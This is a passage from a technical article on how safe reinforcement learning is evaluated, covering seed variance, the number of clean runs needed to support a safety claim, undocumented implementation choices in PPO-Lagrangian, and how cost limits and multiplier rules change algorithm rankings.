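Adding seeds makes the average more precise, but the average still doesn't show that some runs violate the limit. The 95% interval for the five runs is 22 ± 27, which is too wide to support any claim. With 200 runs in the same proportions, it would shrink to about 22 ± 3, entirely below the limit, yet 40 of the 200 policies would still be unsafe. The interval shrinks with more runs because it measures uncertainty about the average, while the variation between runs stays the same. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*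 (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) makes this point about reward.

They also show that the standard deviation can mislead. They trained PPO and SAC, another common algorithm, 100 times each on 59 tasks. Only about 32% of the resulting distributions were compatible with a bell curve, and many were lopsided or had two peaks. On a task where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, 30% of PPO runs failed and scored close to zero. A plot of the average plus or minus one standard deviation leaves out all the failures. If 30% of runs score 0 and the rest score 100, the average is 70 and the standard deviation is 46, so the band runs from 24 to 116.

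A published average and standard deviation can sometimes reveal a run that exceeded the cost limit. Because cost is never negative, the standard deviation of three results is at most √3 (about 1.73) times their average, and it reaches that maximum only if two of them are zero. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report several results at this maximum. Their method, O3SRL, learns from recorded data instead of by trial and error. They trained it and eight competing methods with three seeds per task, tested each policy on 20 episodes, and expressed cost as a multiple of the limit, so a value up to 1 counts as safe. The third column below is calculated from the second.

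| Method and task | Reported cost | Implied cost of the three runs | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| O3SRL, drone running | 0.68 ± 1.18 | about 0, 0 and 2.0 | Safe |
| O3SRL, ball running (looser limit) | 0.71 ± 1.24 | about 0, 0 and 2.1 | Safe |
| CPQ, ball circling | 1.11 ± 1.92 | about 0, 0 and 3.3 | Unsafe |
| CCAC, ball circling | 10.19 ± 17.65 | about 0, 0 and 31 | Unsafe |

In all four cases, two runs had almost no cost and one broke the limit. The label depends only on whether the third run's cost was more than three times the limit, which would put the average of the three above the limit. O3SRL's bad runs exceeded the limit by less than the others did, which counts in its favour. But the paper's statement that O3SRL satisfies the constraint on all eight main tasks is true only of averages. On the drone task, one run in three had about twice the permitted cost.

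### How many clean runs a claim needs

The natural alternative to averaging is to count the runs that violate the limit. If a share q of all possible runs would violate it, n independent runs will all pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 20%, three seeds will all pass 51% of the time (0.8³ = 0.512), so a three-seed experiment is slightly more likely than not to miss the problem.

The same formula gives the number of clean runs needed to rule out a given share. To rule out q at 95% confidence, n clean runs in a row must have a probability of at most 5% when the share really is q:

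(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q).

For q = 10%, this is 2.996 / 0.1054 = 28.4, so it takes 29 clean runs. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. The largest share that n clean runs can't rule out is therefore about 3/n, which gives the earlier figure of 3% for 100 clean episodes.

| Clean runs, no violations | Chance of this result if 20% of runs violate | Largest violating share not ruled out | Shortcut 3/n |
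|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 33% | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 11% | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 1% | 14% | 15% |
| 29 | 0.2% | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| 59 | under 0.001% | 4.9% | 5.1% |

The shortcut works poorly for three or five runs but well for about 20 or more. The 95% means that an algorithm with a violating share of 10% or more would produce 29 clean runs less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the share is below 10%, which would also depend on what was known beforehand. If one of the runs violates, ruling out 10% takes 46 runs instead of 29.

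The calculation assumes that researchers report every run. Suppose instead that a team trains an algorithm ten times and reports only the best three runs, a practice that Henderson and colleagues criticised. If 60% of the algorithm's runs violate the limit, there is still an 83% chance that all three reported runs stay within it.

More test episodes can't replace more training runs. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses 10,000 test episodes per method, which can measure the failure rates of the ten policies it tests very precisely. But those episodes provide only ten runs' worth of evidence about the next policy the same algorithm would produce. Even if all ten runs were free of violations, up to 26% of the algorithm's runs could still produce a policy that commits them.

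A small sample of seeds matters less when a user can train several policies in an accurate simulator, test each for thousands of episodes, and deploy a safe one that doesn't change afterwards. But this changes the safety claim, because the safety then comes from the testing, and the algorithm only has to produce a good policy occasionally. Selecting policies this way doesn't help when a robot learns in the real world, because a bad run does its damage before anyone can discard it.

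Long training times are a weaker reason to use few seeds than they were in 2021, at least for simulated robots. One PPO run of 500 million steps on the *CRAX* robot-arm task took 13 minutes on a single GPU, so 29 runs would take a little over six hours. Chemingui and colleagues needed about 20 minutes per run, or just under ten hours for 29. Training time is still an obstacle on slower simulators. The *CRAX* team finished their full evaluation in two weeks and estimate that it would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium, the suite that Ji and colleagues used to test CPO.

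### Where extra seeds changed little

Seeds matter less for some algorithms and tasks than for others. Tanaka and Mahmood found less variation between runs with SAC than with PPO, and on the easier *CRAX* tasks ten seeds were plenty to estimate an average.

Average cost may be steadier than reward for methods that control it. *CRAX* varied the general training settings of several methods one at a time, with three seeds per setting. On the block-pushing task, PPO-Lagrangian's reward ranged from 4.7 to 81.2, while its average cost stayed between 24.6 and 25.1. This is plausible because its multiplier keeps pushing cost back towards the limit.

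Two other results from the same benchmark weaken this reassurance. With its default settings, PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost on the pushing task of 25.2 over three seeds in a longer sweep, but 17.6 over ten seeds in the main results. The settings and training length were nominally the same, although the two experiments may have measured cost differently. If the seeds caused the difference, running only three was enough to change the label from safe to unsafe.

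A method that steers cost towards the limit of 25 will also land slightly above it about as often as slightly below. PPO-PID, a Lagrangian method with a more responsive multiplier, counts as safe on only half of the medium-difficulty tasks, but its four failures exceeded the limit by just 0.2 to 1.5. New seeds could easily reverse those failures, and few users would care about such small excesses. PPO-Sauté counts as safe on a quarter of the same tasks, and its failures exceeded the limit by 36 to 255. For methods that steer cost towards the limit, a count of violating runs is informative only if the researchers decide beforehand how large an excess matters.

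Chemingui and colleagues tested whether more seeds would change their results by adding three new seeds to their original three and comparing the three-seed averages with the six-seed averages. O3SRL's average cost stayed within the limit on all eight tasks, and they concluded that the method is stable.

However, some of the six-seed figures are impossible if they include the original three runs, even allowing for rounding. Cost can't be negative, so even three new runs with zero cost would only halve the average. On the drone's circling task, the average fell from 0.23 to 0.02, but the lowest possible value was about 0.11. On the car's circling task it fell from 0.11 to 0.04, and on the car's running task from 0.02 to 0.00.

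All of these costs are far below the limit, so the discrepancy doesn't overturn the claim about averages, but it means the six-seed column can't be the original three results plus three more. A copying error or a change in the code between the two experiments could explain the difference. The team may also have trained all six seeds afresh and got different costs for the original three.

### Different results from the same seed

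Two runs with the same seed can give different results because the seed controls only the random numbers the program draws. Agarwal and colleagues count runs instead of seeds for this reason. Many calculations on a GPU add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary between runs. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can change the last digits of the sum. In reinforcement learning, a change that small can eventually lead the agent to choose a different action, which leads to a different state and so to different training data, and the two runs then diverge further.

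Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much each source of randomness in training changes the results. They wrote a version of deep Q-learning, an algorithm that learns to play video games, in which they could control each source separately. With everything fixed, five runs on the game Breakout produced identical networks. They then let one source vary at a time and trained five runs for each. When only the order of the GPU's arithmetic could vary, the final scores had a standard deviation of 12% of their average. The order affects rounding, and the agents played identically for tens of thousands of steps before a rounding difference changed an action.

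Other sources had larger effects. Different starting weights alone gave 44%, and randomness in the game gave 38%. These percentages are rough because they come from five runs per source on a single game, and the ranking could change in a larger experiment. The finding that GPU rounding affects results is more secure, because nothing else differed between those runs.

The same code, with every source of randomness fixed, gave different learning curves on two machines with different GPUs, operating systems and software versions. To reproduce a cost figure exactly, other researchers would therefore need the same hardware and software as well as the published seeds, with the GPU set to add numbers in a fixed order.

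Repeating a training run exactly would test only part of a safety claim. Nagarajan and colleagues value exact repetition because it lets others investigate a surprising result without wondering whether they have set something up wrongly. But if an algorithm violates its safety limit in one run out of five, and the published seed produced a safe run, every exact repetition will also be safe. Researchers need to train the algorithm with new seeds to find the violation.

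## Choices in the code that papers do not describe

Training a program again with new seeds does not change any of the decisions in its code. A team that reimplements the algorithm has to make many of those decisions itself, because papers leave them out, and the results can change as much as if it had picked a different algorithm. Researchers have studied this most closely for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the basis of PPO-Lagrangian and most of the other safe-learning methods in *CRAX*. These studies measured reward, but many of the same choices also affect cost.

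### How PPO updates a policy

PPO is a simplified successor to Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the algorithm that CPO extends. Like CPO, TRPO directly limits the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. PPO uses a cheaper method to keep each change small, based on two numbers for each action in the data. The ratio

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

compares how likely the new and old policies are to choose action a in state s. The advantage A estimates how much better that action was than the old policy's average choice in the same state. PPO then maximises the average of

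min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearer end of the range. Suppose ε = 0.2 and the old policy chose a good action 10% of the time. The objective grows until the new policy chooses that action 12% of the time and is flat from there on, so a larger change brings no further gain.

PPO-Lagrangian keeps this update and changes only the advantage. It uses A_R − λA_C, the reward advantage minus the multiplier times the cost advantage.

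### Where PPO's lead over TRPO came from

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, listed nine details in OpenAI's standard PPO code that the original PPO paper barely described or left out. They had enough computing power to switch four of them on and off in every combination:

- value clipping, which limits how far the network that predicts future reward can change in one update
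- reward scaling, which divides rewards by a running measure of their spread
- a special scheme for the networks' starting weights
- a learning rate that shrinks during training

"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" tested four details of PPO's code: value clipping, reward scaling, how the network's weights are initialized, and lowering the learning rate during training. The study tried all 16 combinations of including or omitting these details on two simulated walking robots, with five seeds each and the best learning rate for each combination. Every detail except value clipping had a large effect on reward, and PPO needed the other three to reach its highest scores.

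They then compared PPO and TRPO with and without such details. The table gives the average rewards, each based on at least 80 trained agents.

| Task | TRPO | PPO without the details | TRPO with the details | Standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 2,735 | 3,050 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,142 | 2,466 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 674 | 1,030 | 806 |

Standard PPO, which includes the implementation details, beats plain TRPO, which lacks them, by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Without the details in either algorithm, PPO's lead disappears on Walker2d and shrinks to 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid. By this comparison, the details account for at least 60% of the lead on every task. With the details in both algorithms, PPO leads by 242 on Walker2d and 47 on Hopper, and TRPO leads by 224 on Humanoid. This second comparison may favor TRPO, because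 Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of details for TRPO but gave PPO the standard one.

Clipping, the defining feature of PPO, mattered less than expected. A version with the implementation details but no clipping scored 2,867, 2,371 and 831 on the three tasks, better on each than the version with clipping but without those details. Clipping also doesn't keep the ratios within their range. All ratios equal 1 at the start of an update, so the first step is the same as without clipping. Once a ratio has left the range, the objective is flat and doesn't pull it back.

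How far each update moved the policy depended partly on implementation details. In the stripped-down PPO, the KL divergence per update rose throughout training, while in standard PPO it peaked halfway and then fell. This matters for safety because bounds like CPO's depend on the size of each policy change. In a method built on PPO, code that the paper doesn't mention can affect that size.

### Fifty choices and three versions of TRPO

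Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to more than 50 choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. They sorted the choices into eight groups and varied one group at a time while keeping the others at good default settings, because agents with entirely random settings learned very little.

Some choices that seemed minor had large effects. Shrinking the starting weights in the policy network's last layer raised reward on Humanoid by 66%, although papers rarely mention how these weights are set. Rescaling the value network's targets was crucial on two robots but significantly hurt performance on a third. Other choices barely mattered, including which of two common optimisers trained the networks. It is hard to tell which choices matter without running the experiment.

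Henderson and colleagues compared complete programs. They ran three public versions of TRPO five times each, with matching settings as far as the code allowed:

| Version of TRPO | Reward on Hopper | Reward on HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors' code | 2,674 | 1,939 |
| rllab | 1,303 | 834 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |

OpenAI's version was the best of the three on Hopper and by far the worst on HalfCheetah. Some of the difference comes from a substantial design choice, since rllab offered only a simple linear model for predicting future reward. But all three programs had the same name, so a researcher who wanted a weak baseline for a new method could have chosen one without altering any code. Henderson and colleagues recommend that anyone who reimplements a baseline first check that it matches the original program's results.

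### Choices that change how the agent learns to limit cost

No comparable study has switched such details on and off and measured the effect on cost. The effects of several choices can still be inferred from how the algorithms work, and public implementations differ in these choices.

**Discounting.** The limit can apply to the plain total of cost or to a total that discounts later costs. With γ = 0.99, an agent that spends every step in a hazard has a discounted total of about 100. A limit of 25 on the discounted total therefore allows the agent to spend about a quarter of its time in hazards, or 250 steps in an episode of 1,000. The same limit on the plain total allows 25 steps.

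Many programs mix discounted and undiscounted costs. OmniSafe updates the Lagrange multiplier from the undiscounted cost of whole episodes, but applies a discount factor when it estimates how each action affects future cost. If that factor is 0.99, a cost incurred 300 steps ahead counts in full toward the multiplier but at only 5% of its value in the estimate used to choose actions.

*CRAX* gives an example with PPO-Sauté, a method that shows the agent how much of its cost budget remains. On a task where a point robot has to reach goals with a cost limit of 25, PPO-Sauté's average cost was 99.8 with a budget discount of 0.95, 93.6 with 0.99 and 0.2 with 0.999. Plain PPO's cost on this task was about 100. If the program compares discounted cost with the full limit of 25, the first two settings allow far more cost than plain PPO incurs. With the third setting, the agent stayed safe but earned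 a negative reward.

**Normalising the cost advantage.** PPO programs usually subtract the average from the advantages and divide by their standard deviation. The documentation in OmniSafe's code describes this treatment for both reward and cost, but the code only subtracts the average from the cost advantages. This changes how large the multiplier λ must be for cost to matter as much as reward. For example, if the cost advantages have a standard deviation of 0.2 and only the reward advantages are divided by theirs, λ has to reach 5 before cost carries as much weight as reward. Dividing both would lower that to 1.

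Dividing by the standard deviation also raises the penalty for each violation as violations become rarer, even if λ stays the same. If violations happen on 1% of steps, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so dividing by it multiplies the weight of each violation by about 10. If they happen on 0.01% of steps, the factor is about 100.

**Starting value and learning rate of the multiplier.** OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that setting either the starting value or the learning rate too high can lead to low reward, and setting it too low can lead to violations. A multiplier that starts near zero gives cost almost no weight at first. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* gives a starting value of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.035. The Adam optimiser makes steps of roughly the learning rate while cost stays above the limit, so the multiplier needs about 29 updates to reach 1. Results for the final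 policy leave out any violations during those updates.

**Data per update.** The multiplier responds to an estimate of average cost, which is noisier when it comes from fewer episodes. OmniSafe's benchmark script collects 20,000 steps per update for long runs, and its suggested setting for runs a tenth as long is 2,048. If each episode lasts 1,000 steps, those settings give about 20 episodes and two episodes per update. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 50, the estimate is typically off by about 11 with 20 episodes and 35 with two. *Safety First*, a student project by Bradie, Haas and colleagues that used OmniSafe, found that the number of steps per update affected its safety algorithms more than any other setting it tested.

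**Time limits.** When a time limit ends an episode, the program can treat future cost as zero or estimate the cost that would have followed. If cost accumulates steadily and the agent can't tell how much time is left, assuming zero makes the average estimate of future cost about 10% too low for 1,000-step episodes with γ = 0.99. For 200-step episodes, such as the robot arm's in *CRAX*, it is about 43% too low. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that this choice had no effect on reward, but they suggest this is because all their episodes had a 1,000-step limit. A Lagrangian method would partly correct the error because its multiplier responds to the cost that actually occurred.

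Episodes that end early for other reasons also affect the measured cost. If an episode ends when the robot falls over, a robot that falls after 100 steps can spend at most 100 steps in a hazard, so a policy that falls often can look safer than one that stays upright.

### Choices that change the reported cost of the same policy

Other choices change the reported results without affecting training. A PPO policy normally chooses actions at random from a distribution. For evaluation, a researcher can keep this randomness or make the agent always take the distribution's central action. Andrychowicz and colleagues kept it, while FSRL, another library of safe-learning algorithms, removes it by default. A robot that passes close to a hazard may avoid it when taking the central action but enter it when acting randomly. Randomness can also improve the safety results, for instance by freeing a robot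 that is stuck inside a hazard.

The main text of *CRAX* refers to 128 evaluation episodes of the final policy, while an appendix attributes the reported figures to training episodes, in which actions are random. If the main results and the sweeps used different kinds of episodes, that could explain why PPO-Lagrangian's average cost on the block-pushing task differed between them.

Researchers can bias a safety result through their choice of which checkpoint, or saved version of the policy, to report. Suppose a run saves ten checkpoints, each with a true average cost of 30 against a limit of 25, and the team tests each on ten episodes. If the standard deviation between episodes is 50, each checkpoint has about a 38% chance of a measured average within the limit, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is 99%. A team that reports the checkpoint with the lowest measured cost would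 then nearly always report a policy that appears to meet the limit, although none of the ten does. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes would remove the bias.

Smoothing can hide a short period of danger. If nine batches of episodes have an average cost of 15 and the tenth has 115, the ten-batch moving average is 25. Averaging over seeds as well hides even more. FSRL's *Benchmarks*, for example, shows curves averaged over three seeds.

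Removing outliers does the most harm when the data record rare violations. OmniSafe's *Case Study* plots the distribution of episode costs over whole training runs for several algorithms, with five seeds and four tasks. According to the captions, the plots omit points beyond three standard deviations. Yet the page uses the largest violation as one of its two measures of an algorithm's stability, and such a filter is most likely to remove the largest violations.

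A simple case shows how much can disappear. Suppose a share p of episodes each have cost H and the rest have none. The average is pH and the standard deviation is H√(p(1 − p)), so each bad episode lies

√((1 − p) / p)

standard deviations above the average. This is more than 3 whenever p is below 10%. H has dropped out of the formula, so the filter removes all the bad episodes however severe they are. If 5% of episodes have a cost of 1,000, the true average is 50, twice the usual limit, and the filtered record shows a perfect zero. The erratic policy from Tetteh and Fleming's example, with ten bad episodes in 100, sits exactly at three standard deviations and just survives the filter. With nine bad episodes, it would appear to have none.

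Real costs vary more than this, so the filter would often leave some violations in place. OmniSafe also disclosed the filter and applied it to every algorithm, and removing a few extreme points can make a plot easier to read. The page's main finding, that PPO-Lagrangian has larger extremes than methods with steadier control, was still visible after filtering. But the filter favours algorithms with rare, severe violations over those with frequent, mild ones, and the page doesn't give the number of points removed.

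### Three programs called PPO-Lagrangian

The default settings of three public versions show how little the name determines:

| | SafePO | FSRL | *CRAX* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit per episode | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| How the multiplier changes | Adds up past excess cost | PID control | Adds up past excess cost |
| Starting value | 0.001 | No separate setting | 0 |
| Learning rate or control settings | 0.035 | 0.05, 0.0005 and 0.1 | 3 |

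PID control also responds to the current excess and its trend, so FSRL's "PPO-Lagrangian" is closer to the method that *CRAX* calls PPO-PID and ranks separately.

The learning rates for the multiplier λ in SafePO and *CRAX* differ by a factor of 86, but the resulting updates differ much less. *CRAX* applies its limit to cost per step. An episode with a cost of 50 exceeds the limit by 25, or 0.025 per step over 1,000 steps, so the standard update raises λ by 3 × 0.025 = 0.075. SafePO uses Adam, and its first step is about 0.035. If someone copied the value 3 into SafePO, λ would change 86 times as fast as SafePO's developers intended.

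FSRL's code also includes an option to use the smaller last-layer weights that Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend, and cites their paper, but the option is off by default.

Even a library's own description can differ from its code. In OmniSafe's explanation of the algorithm, the multiplier changes after the policy updates are complete, but in the code it changes first. The effect is probably small, since the order only determines whether a batch's excess cost influences the current policy update or the next one. Still, a reimplementation based on the explanation would be a slightly different algorithm.

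Different implementations of the same algorithm can produce similar results. *CRAX* compared its PPO-Lagrangian with OmniSafe's on a four-legged robot with a speed limit, using ten seeds and two million steps for each. Both reached a reward of about 3,000, with costs that oscillated around 25. The *CRAX* version reached these levels in about half as many steps and overshot the limit less. The two implementations ran on different simulators, which may explain some of the difference.

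The code visibly affected the reward at the start of training, which was about −175 for OmniSafe and −10 for *CRAX*. OmniSafe's agent could choose actions outside the permitted range and received an energy penalty for them before the simulator clipped them. The *CRAX* program kept every action within the range from the beginning.

### Settings that moved reward much more than cost

The best evidence that cost is robust to such choices comes from the *CRAX* sweeps, which used three seeds per setting on the easiest versions of three tasks: reaching goals, pushing a block and reaching with a robot arm. One sweep varied general PPO settings, including the learning rate, the clipping range and a bonus for keeping actions random. A second varied the settings that control safety.

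On the first two tasks, the average cost of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS (which limits each policy update with a trust region) nearly always stayed within about 1.5 of the limit of 25. The highest average cost was 28.3, for PPO-PID set to respond weakly to the current excess over the limit. Raising PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier learning rate from 3 to 10 or 30 hardly changed its cost on these tasks.

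Settings mattered more on the robot arm. PPO-Lagrangian's average cost there was 28.3 with the highest multiplier learning rate and 32.0 without the randomness bonus. P3O, which raises a penalty while cost is too high, had a cost of 32.2 with its default settings and 49.8 with a lower learning rate. PPO-Sauté also responded strongly to its discount, so the safety of two of the five methods depended on settings that many papers would put in an appendix.

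The other three methods keep pushing measured cost back towards the limit, which compensates for many changes elsewhere in the program but not for measuring cost badly. If a program feeds discounted cost into the multiplier, it will bring discounted cost to 25 and leave the undiscounted total much higher. The sweeps didn't vary choices that affect only measurement, such as how to choose checkpoints or handle outliers, and they recorded cost only at the end of training.

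Reward changed far more, and one PPO setting was enough to change a ranking. The *CRAX* team lowered the clipping range ε from 0.3 to 0.1, which makes PPO more cautious about changing the policy. These were the results on the block-pushing task:

| Method | Reward, ε = 0.3 | Reward, ε = 0.1 | Cost, ε = 0.3 | Cost, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 81.2 | 24.6 | 24.9 |
| PPO-PID | 31.4 | 81.4 | 25.2 | 25.1 |
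| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 | 25.3 | 25.9 |
| FOCOPS (doesn't use ε) | 50.3 | 50.3 | 24.2 | 24.2 |

FOCOPS earned the most reward of the four methods with the default clipping value of 0.3, but the least, by about 30 points, with 0.1. Tuning FOCOPS as well would narrow the gap, but its best result on this task in either sweep was 71.2, and that came from a longer run. The benchmark's main results use 0.3 for every method that clips, and in them FOCOPS is the best safe method for pushing the block on the easiest level. That ranking reflects a default that was tuned in Brax, the source of the PPO code, for walking robots with no cost limit.

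## The choice of cost limit and multiplier rule

Most of the results so far use Safety Gym's cost limit of 25, which later papers have largely kept. *CSPO*, for example, compares twelve algorithms on nine tasks at a limit of 25, and tries other limits only for its own method on one task. A designer whose robot can tolerate only ten unsafe steps per episode needs to know whether such results still hold at a limit of 10. Spoor and colleagues tested this for Lagrangian methods in 2,480 training runs and found that the best method usually changed with the limit.

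### Fixed multipliers and two automatic rules

The study covers eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four, a point robot circles, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. In the other four, a robot must run without breaking a speed limit. Every run trains PPO with a Lagrangian penalty for 35 million steps, using the OmniSafe library.

Most of the runs hold the multiplier λ fixed. For each task, Spoor and colleagues tried 25 values between 0.1 and 10, with ten seeds each, and plotted average reward against average cost over the last 5% of training. These plots estimate the Pareto frontier, the most reward that a policy can earn at each level of cost. The steeper the frontier, the more reward a policy loses when the cost limit is tightened slightly.

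They used these curves to find the fixed multiplier that should bring cost to a given limit. They scaled the training signals so that λ = 1 gives reward and cost equal weight on every task. Even so, the multiplier for a limit of 25 ranged from 0.73 for pushing the box to 4.33 for pressing buttons. On the goal task, it rose from 2.31 to 4.67 when the limit dropped from 25 to 10.

The remaining 480 runs compare this fixed multiplier with two rules that adjust λ during training. One rule, gradient ascent, is the basic Lagrangian update from the first section. It adds η (J_C − d) to λ at each update.

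The other rule borrows PID control (proportional, integral, derivative) from engineering, where thermostats and cruise controls use it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed it in 2020 to damp the oscillations of gradient ascent:

λ ← max(0, K_P · e + K_I · I + K_D · Δ)

where:

- e is the current excess, J_C − d.
- I is the running total of past excesses, which can't fall below zero.
- Δ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if cost fell.
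- K_P, K_I and K_D are settings that the user chooses.

When K_P and K_D are zero, only the running total remains, and the rule behaves much like gradient ascent. The K_P term adds a penalty that disappears as soon as cost returns to the limit, and the K_D term reacts to rising cost before the cost reaches the limit.

### Results at two limits

The table gives the average final cost on the four navigation tasks, with costs above the limit in bold. The last column shows the option that earned the most reward among those within the limit.

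| Task | Limit | Fixed multiplier | Gradient ascent | PID | Best within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 4.1 | Fixed |
| Circle | 25 | 4.8 | 19.9 | 23.4 | PID |
| Goal | 10 | 8.5 | 9.1 | **27.5** | Gradient ascent |
| Goal | 25 | **25.5** | **25.5** | **30.8** | None |
| Button | 10 | **11.4** | 7.8 | **15.6** | Gradient ascent |
| Button | 25 | 14.1 | **26.7** | 24.9 | PID |
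| Push | 10 | **11.9** | 8.9 | **10.7** | Gradient ascent |
| Push | 25 | **28.1** | **25.4** | 20.4 | PID |

On the button and pushing tasks, someone who tested only at a cost limit of 10 would choose gradient ascent, and someone who tested only at 25 would choose PID. The speed tasks, with limits of 25 and 400, show similar changes. The best option differs between the two limits on seven of the eight tasks. The exception is the two-legged Walker2d, where gradient ascent is best at both.

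Several of these verdicts depend on small differences. On the button task with a limit of 25, PID passes with an average cost of 24.9 and gradient ascent fails with 26.7. However, the standard deviation between runs was 8.4 for PID and only 2.3 for gradient ascent. If the runs were normally distributed, about half of the PID runs would violate the limit and about one in six would have a cost above 33. Hardly any gradient-ascent runs would go that high, so a cautious designer might prefer gradient ascent even though it failed. On the goal task with the same limit, the fixed multiplier and gradient ascent exceed the limit by only half an unsafe step per episode.

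The PID result on the goal task is much more certain, because its cost of 27.5 when the limit was 10 has a standard deviation of only 2.1 over ten seeds. PID's reward there was 22.3, compared with 6.6 for gradient ascent, so a reader who saw only the rewards would think PID was the better method.

The same numerical limit is also much stricter on some tasks than on others. Lowering the limit from 25 to 10 cut gradient ascent's reward by about 70% on the goal task but did not reduce it on the circle task. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing each task at two or three limits, taken from steep and flat parts of its frontier. They suggest 15 and 40 for the goal task, and 50 and 150 for the button task. They do not suggest the customary limit of 25 for any task.

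Spoor and colleagues' fixed multiplier, λ*, is a weaker benchmark than its name suggests. Its policies exceeded the cost limit in seven of the 16 combinations of task and limit, and in others they were far too cautious. On the four-legged Ant with a limit of 25, λ* produced an average cost of 0.5 and a reward of −2,602, while both automatic rules achieved rewards above 3,300. Spoor and colleagues attribute some of the misses to the smoothing of their curves. A fixed multiplier also can't correct a run that starts to go wrong. On Ant with a limit of 400, the standard deviation of its cost across runs was 296.

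Gradient ascent was the most reliable of the three at meeting the limit. It exceeded the limit in four of the 16 combinations, always at a limit of 25 and never by more than 3.

### How much of this is about PID control

Spoor and colleagues tested PID with only one group of settings, with K_P and K_I at 0.0001 and K_D at zero. They say that leaving out the derivative term is the most common choice in practice, and they list the lack of tuning as a limitation, which may be serious. When cost is 20 above the limit, the K_P term adds a negligible 0.002 to the multiplier. PID with these settings is therefore essentially gradient ascent with a step of 0.0001, while the gradient-ascent runs used a step of 0.035, which is 350 times as large.

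On the goal task, the multiplier starts at 1, and the fixed multiplier that met the limit of 10 was 4.67. For the PID rule to reach that value, the total excess of cost over the limit must be 3.67 / 0.0001 = 36,700. At one update per 20,000 steps, a run has 1,750 updates, so cost would have to exceed the limit by 21 on average throughout training. On the circle task, where PID met the limit of 10, the required multiplier was 1.07, very close to the starting value. The poor results for PID therefore probably reflect slow settings more than a flaw in PID control. FSRL's default for K_P is 500 times as large.

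*CSPO* includes a PID baseline on the same goal task, also using OmniSafe and a cost limit of 25. This baseline almost met the limit, with a cost of 25.1, but barely learned the task, with a reward of 6.4. Spoor and colleagues report a PID method that learned the task, with a reward of 24.7, but exceeded the limit, with a cost of 30.8. The two papers' results for gradient ascent are much closer, with rewards of 21.8 and 22.8 and costs of 22.0 and 25.5. Different PID settings are the most likely explanation for the gap in the PID results, though the papers also differ in the number of seeds and how they average.

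The multiplier's effect can also vary between tasks when nothing else changes. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for one trained model with its multiplier active and with it set to zero. The multiplier lowered average cost in every environment except Ant, where it raised the average.

### Rankings at other limits, and limits that do not bind

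Penalty methods can show the same dependence on the limit. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024) compared their algorithm, e-COP, with P3O on a circle task, using five runs each. At a limit of 10, e-COP earned 110.5 and P3O earned 89.1, and the 95% intervals did not overlap. In a separate experiment at a limit of 20, most of that advantage was gone. The best version of e-COP earned 168.6 and P3O earned 162.4, a difference well within the margin of error. Agnihotri and colleagues also found that e-COP could keep its settings when the limit changed, while other methods might need retuning. Any comparison at a new limit would then partly test how well each method's old settings suit that limit.

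A limit can also be so loose that it makes no difference. Plain PPO, which ignores cost, met the limit of 25 on the easiest versions of two *CRAX* tasks. Its cost was 20.2 for a humanoid walking under a low ceiling and 15.0 for a two-legged robot stepping around hazards. On the humanoid task, PPO also earned more reward than any of the safe methods, so it ranks first on the benchmark. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on seven of the eight easiest tasks, but only the five passes on tasks where plain PPO exceeded the limit are evidence that it can control cost.

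A Lagrangian method should in theory do as well as plain PPO when the cost limit doesn't bind. The *CRAX* version starts its multiplier at zero and keeps it there as long as cost is below the limit. On the humanoid task, PPO-Lagrangian scored 2,793 and PPO scored 5,230, even though no method's average cost exceeded the limit at any point in training. The gap probably comes from chance or from other differences between the two programs, but a reader could easily mistake it for an effect of the safety constraint.

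Whether a limit binds also depends on the algorithm. Unconstrained SAC exceeded a cost of 25 on the same humanoid task. Running the method under test without its constraint would show whether the limit is loose, and most benchmarks already include an unconstrained version.

Other results from *CRAX* are more favourable to the usual practice. *CRAX* trained PPO-Lagrangian at limits of 15, 25 and 35, and the method adapted its cost to each limit on every task. Tightening the limit by 10 reduced reward much more than loosening it by 10 increased it. Together with the gradient-ascent results from Spoor and colleagues, these results suggest that the standard rule's ability to control average cost carries over fairly well to moderately different limits, but its reward and its rank among other methods do not.

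### A multiplier for language models

Developers of language models also use this technique. They usually train a chatbot's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people judge helpfulness and harmlessness together, the reward model's score combines two aims that often conflict. For instance, refusing to explain how to make a weapon is harmless but unhelpful.

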